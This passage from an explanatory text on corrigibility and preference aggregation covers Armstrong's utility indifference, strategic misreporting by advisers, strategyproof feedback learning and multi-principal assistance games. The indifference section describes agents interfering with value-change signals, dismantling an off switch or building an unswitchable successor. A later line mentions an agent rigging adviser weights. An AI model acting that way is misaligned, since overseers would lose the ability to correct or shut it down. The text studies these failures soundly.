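An earlier remedy lets people change the agent's values and removes its motive to interfere. Armstrong first proposed it in 2010 for an off switch. The designer adjusts the utility function so that the agent values being shut down exactly as much as continuing to run, without giving it false beliefs about the switch.

In the 2015 version, the agent maximises *u* until a signal tells it to maximise *v*. The signal has a tiny chance of failing permanently. Write *u*→*v* for the case in which it gets through and *u*→*u* for the case in which it fails. When it gets through, the agent's utility function changes from *u* to

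*v* − E(*v* | *u*→*v*) + E(*u* | *u*→*u*).

The second term subtracts the utility the agent expects under its new values, and the third adds the utility it would have expected under its old ones. Suppose the agent values deaths and expects to cause three, and the signal will switch it to valuing cakes, of which it expects to bake one. Its utility after the change is the number of cakes minus 1 plus 3, which it expects to be 3, the same as if the signal had failed. So it has no reason to block or hasten the signal. After the change, it still tries to bake as many cakes as it can, because the second and third terms are then constants.

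Indifference has serious drawbacks. The agent will sacrifice anything it will value later for a trivial gain under its present values. If the fund followed Ana's values today and was due to switch to Ben's tomorrow, it would drain a marsh today to save the clinic a few pounds. The penalty on closing off options that Krasheninnikov and colleagues use would discourage this. An indifferent agent also has no reason to protect the equipment that updates its values, so it might take the off switch apart for materials, or build a second agent that lacks one.

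An indifferent agent also has no reason to seek advice. Designers could give it a desire to learn, but Armstrong warns that it might then avoid anyone likely to contradict what it had already heard. Indifference therefore suits an agent that people will correct from outside better than it suits the fund, which has to go and find out what it should value.

### When the advisers misreport

If the agent rescales each adviser's scores to run from 0 to 1, Chloe gains nothing by multiplying all her scores by ten. But an adviser can still gain by misreporting a score between the two extremes. With honest scores, the school beats the wetland by 0.63 to 0.60. If Ben lowers his score for the school from his true 6 to 5, its total falls to 0.595 and the wetland wins, which he truly scores at 10.

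Ana can reply by raising her score for the school from 8 to 9, which puts it back in the lead with 0.635. But if Ben then gives the school 0, it gets only 0.50 even if Ana gives it 10. The agent can now learn little more from the scores than which side each adviser is on, and it has lost the information that made the school look like a good compromise.

A cleverer scoring rule can't remove the problem. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a theorem about rules that choose a single winner from people's rankings without using chance. If people may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, then either the same person's favourite always wins or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting. With only two options, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to misreport.

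The theorem does not apply to a random draw by credence, because the draw uses chance. If the agent draws Ben, it builds the project he named, and if it draws somebody else, Ben's report has no effect. He can therefore do no better than name his true favourite. In 1978, Gibbard showed that, roughly speaking, every random rule that gives nobody a reason to lie is a mixture of rules in which a single person chooses from a menu and rules in which only two outcomes are possible.

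The fund could use the second kind by picking two of its three projects at random and holding a weighted vote between them. The school would beat the clinic, and the wetland would beat either, so the wetland would have a two-thirds chance of winning and the school a one-third chance. Unlike the draw, this method can choose the school, but it is worth only 2.7 to Ana, compared with 4 for the draw.

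The draw resists lying only if the advisers' weights don't depend on their reports. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) states this condition explicitly. Guo's method violates it because advisers gain trust by agreeing with the majority. Chloe could improve her chance of being drawn by copying the others on questions she doesn't care about. The agent also must not control the weights, or it could fill the draw with advisers like Gertrude.

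Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to build a draw into a system that answers many questions. One way is to train a model for each person and pick one at random for every question. They prove that a single model whose answers vary at random can match this method's average effect on each person, exactly or as closely as the designers like. The proof assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features.

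A draw ignores how strongly people feel. If a few people would suffer badly from something that most people mildly prefer, the draw will usually pick what the majority prefers, and the loss compared with the best policy has no upper limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the loss for four sets of real preferences, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language models' replies. The loss was limited in all four, because none included a few people with intense preferences opposed to a majority with mild ones. For the language models' replies, however, both the draw and the policy with the highest total left some of the 2,387 participants worse off than if the model had answered at random.

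Guaranteeing each person a minimum prevented this but lowered the average. It also gives people a new reason to lie, because the agent puts extra weight on anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. These calculations measure the loss from keeping reports honest, but not how much people would lie without the draw.

### Lying to a system that learns from feedback

Most systems that learn from human feedback don't use a draw, and *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily people can exploit some of them. In one of its examples, adapted here to the fund's advisers, Ana cares only about patients and Ben only about birds. Plan A delivers half a unit of each, while plan B delivers three-quarters of a unit for patients and nothing for birds. If both advisers are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so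 the agent chooses A. If Ana instead claims to dislike birds as much as she likes patients, her claim cancels Ben's preference. A's total falls to 0.5, below B's 0.75, so the agent chooses B, and Ana gets 0.75 units for patients instead of 0.5.

In the worst case, a single liar can make the learned policy almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about. But Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, without further assumptions, a method that removes every reason to lie cannot guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best possible total, where *k* is the number of people.

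One method limits manipulation by estimating the weight that each person puts on each feature and taking the median instead of the average. If Ana, Ben and Chloe weight birds at 0, 6 and 10, the median is 6 and the average is 5.3. If Chloe writes 1,000 instead of 10, the average rises to 335 but the median stays at 6. The method also allows for errors in the estimates by judging each policy on the least favourable weights consistent with the data. As each person answers more questions, the possible gain from lying shrinks towards zero.

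The guarantee holds only if the agent can vary each feature independently, combining any amount of patient care with any amount of marsh. A fund that must choose one of three fixed projects can't do that. The median, like the draw, also doesn't reflect how strongly a minority feels.

These results seem to conflict with another finding of Wojtowicz and colleagues, that ordinary training on pooled comparisons gives nobody a reason to lie when people never make mistakes and the system faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. An error-free comparison shows which answer a person prefers but not by how much, so nobody can exaggerate. Kleine Buening and colleagues, however, study methods that also estimate how much people care, which is what Ana lied about. An agent that tries to learn how strongly its advisers feel therefore has to accept some risk that they will overstate it.

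*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that annotators answer strategically once they understand how a system combines their answers. One defence it suggests is replacing averages that resemble the Borda count with rules that are harder to manipulate, such as those that always choose an option that beats every other in two-way votes, if one exists. Removing the reason to lie doesn't make influence equal. In the model of repeated curation in *The Alignment Game* (2025), neither of two parties can gain by misreporting, but how the process unfolds still affects each party's influence.

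### Lying to gain weight

Advisers may also lie to gain influence over later decisions. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers phone users who report the probability that, for example, a road is congested. The platform later checks the answer and adjusts each user's weight. Suppose a user gets a weight of 1 if her report is within 0.2 of the truth (1 if the road is congested, 0 if not), 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If she believes the probability is 0.6 and reports that, her expected weight is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If she reports 0.8, it is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so exaggerating doubles her expected influence.

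Hao and Duan prove that several common ways of adjusting weights have this kind of flaw. One of them infers reliability from agreement, as Huang and colleagues' method does, so users can exploit it by siding with the majority. Advisers who want influence for its own sake can similarly exploit Critch and Russell's rule, which multiplies an adviser's weight by the probability she gave to what happened. If Ana is 90% sure of a dry summer, an honest report multiplies her weight by an average of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 before rescaling, while claiming to be certain multiplies it by an average of 0.9.

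One rule multiplies each adviser's weight by 1 − *α*(report − truth)², where *α* is a small constant and the truth is 0 or 1. If an adviser thinks a claim has a 0.6 probability of being true, her expected squared error is 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and 0.28 if she reports 0.8, so she can expect to keep more weight by reporting honestly. Over time, the weighted average also becomes nearly as accurate as the best adviser. However, the proof assumes that each adviser wants a high weight, while her influence depends on her share of the total weight.

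The rule also requires an observable truth to check against. Hao and Duan's main example uses sensors under the road, and nothing similar exists for the value of a wetland. So the fund could use the rule to set its advisers' forecast weights but not their values weights.

### Making lies expensive

An assistance game is a model in which an agent helps one person without knowing her reward function. Because both want the same result, she has an incentive to teach the agent honestly. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people with different reward functions. The people act first, and the agent uses their actions to infer what they want, then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards.

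People then have a reason to act out false preferences. In one test, two people each showed a robot a path across a grid. The second person did best by taking the path she really liked when their preferences were similar, but when their preferences were very different, the best path the researchers' program found for her was misleading. In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that a computer can find such paths quickly, so the difficulty of planning a good lie does not protect against manipulation.

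One proposal is to make the demonstrations matter to the people who give them. Suppose Ben and two others have one vote each on the fund's three projects, and the agent breaks ties at random. Ben's scores, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.625 for the wetland, 0.375 for the school and 0 for the clinic. If the others vote for the school and the clinic, Ben's honest vote for the wetland produces a three-way tie, which is worth an average of 0.333 to him. If he votes for the school instead, it wins and he gets 0.375, so he does better by lying.

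Now suppose each person votes by building a small project of the chosen kind, and this project matters as much to them as the agent's final choice. Ben then gets 0.625 + 0.333 = 0.958 from voting honestly and 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.75 from lying. For this voting method, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues show that the share of possible preferences that give somebody a reason to lie falls from one third to one ninth.

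If the demonstrations matter enough, honesty is best under any rule, because even the smallest lie would lose more than it could gain. Ana would lose 2 points each time she demonstrated a school instead of a clinic, and she could gain at most 10 from the final decision. Six demonstrations would be enough to make honesty best for her, but each would have to matter as much as the real grant. In the paper's grid experiment, the second person had a reason to be honest only when the weight on her own demonstration exceeded 100.

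Even honest demonstrations reveal only each person's favourite option. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it. The fund would miss the school for the same reason. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues suggest letting people choose repeatedly and rewarding only choices they haven't made before, so that they work down their lists. In the worst case, the highest possible total can still exceed the total the agent achieves by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of options.

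Fickinger, Critch and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its users. In less than a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. The researchers think this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where sending offensive messages has consequences. But people also hide sincere opinions at work, so consequences that deter pranks can also distort what honest people report.

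### Who writes down the theories

When an adviser is a moral theory, the person who writes down its scores can misreport them. If Ben stands for a theory, for example, an employee who wants the wetland can enter Ben's score for the school as 5 instead of 6. Even someone who writes the scores honestly has a lot of power over the agent's choice. Szabo and colleagues' firefighting robot followed a theory in which it had little credence because of the stakes they had given it. Whoever writes the prompt for a language model that represents a theory has similar power.

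A random draw deters lying when each person controls only one report, but it doesn't stop a single author who writes up every theory from falsifying them all. The fund could give each theory to a different author and ask for scores before anyone knows how much credence the theory will get. An author who believes in her theory will understand it best, but she also has a motive to exaggerate its stakes, so the fund should ask her to justify her scores using what the theory's defenders have published.
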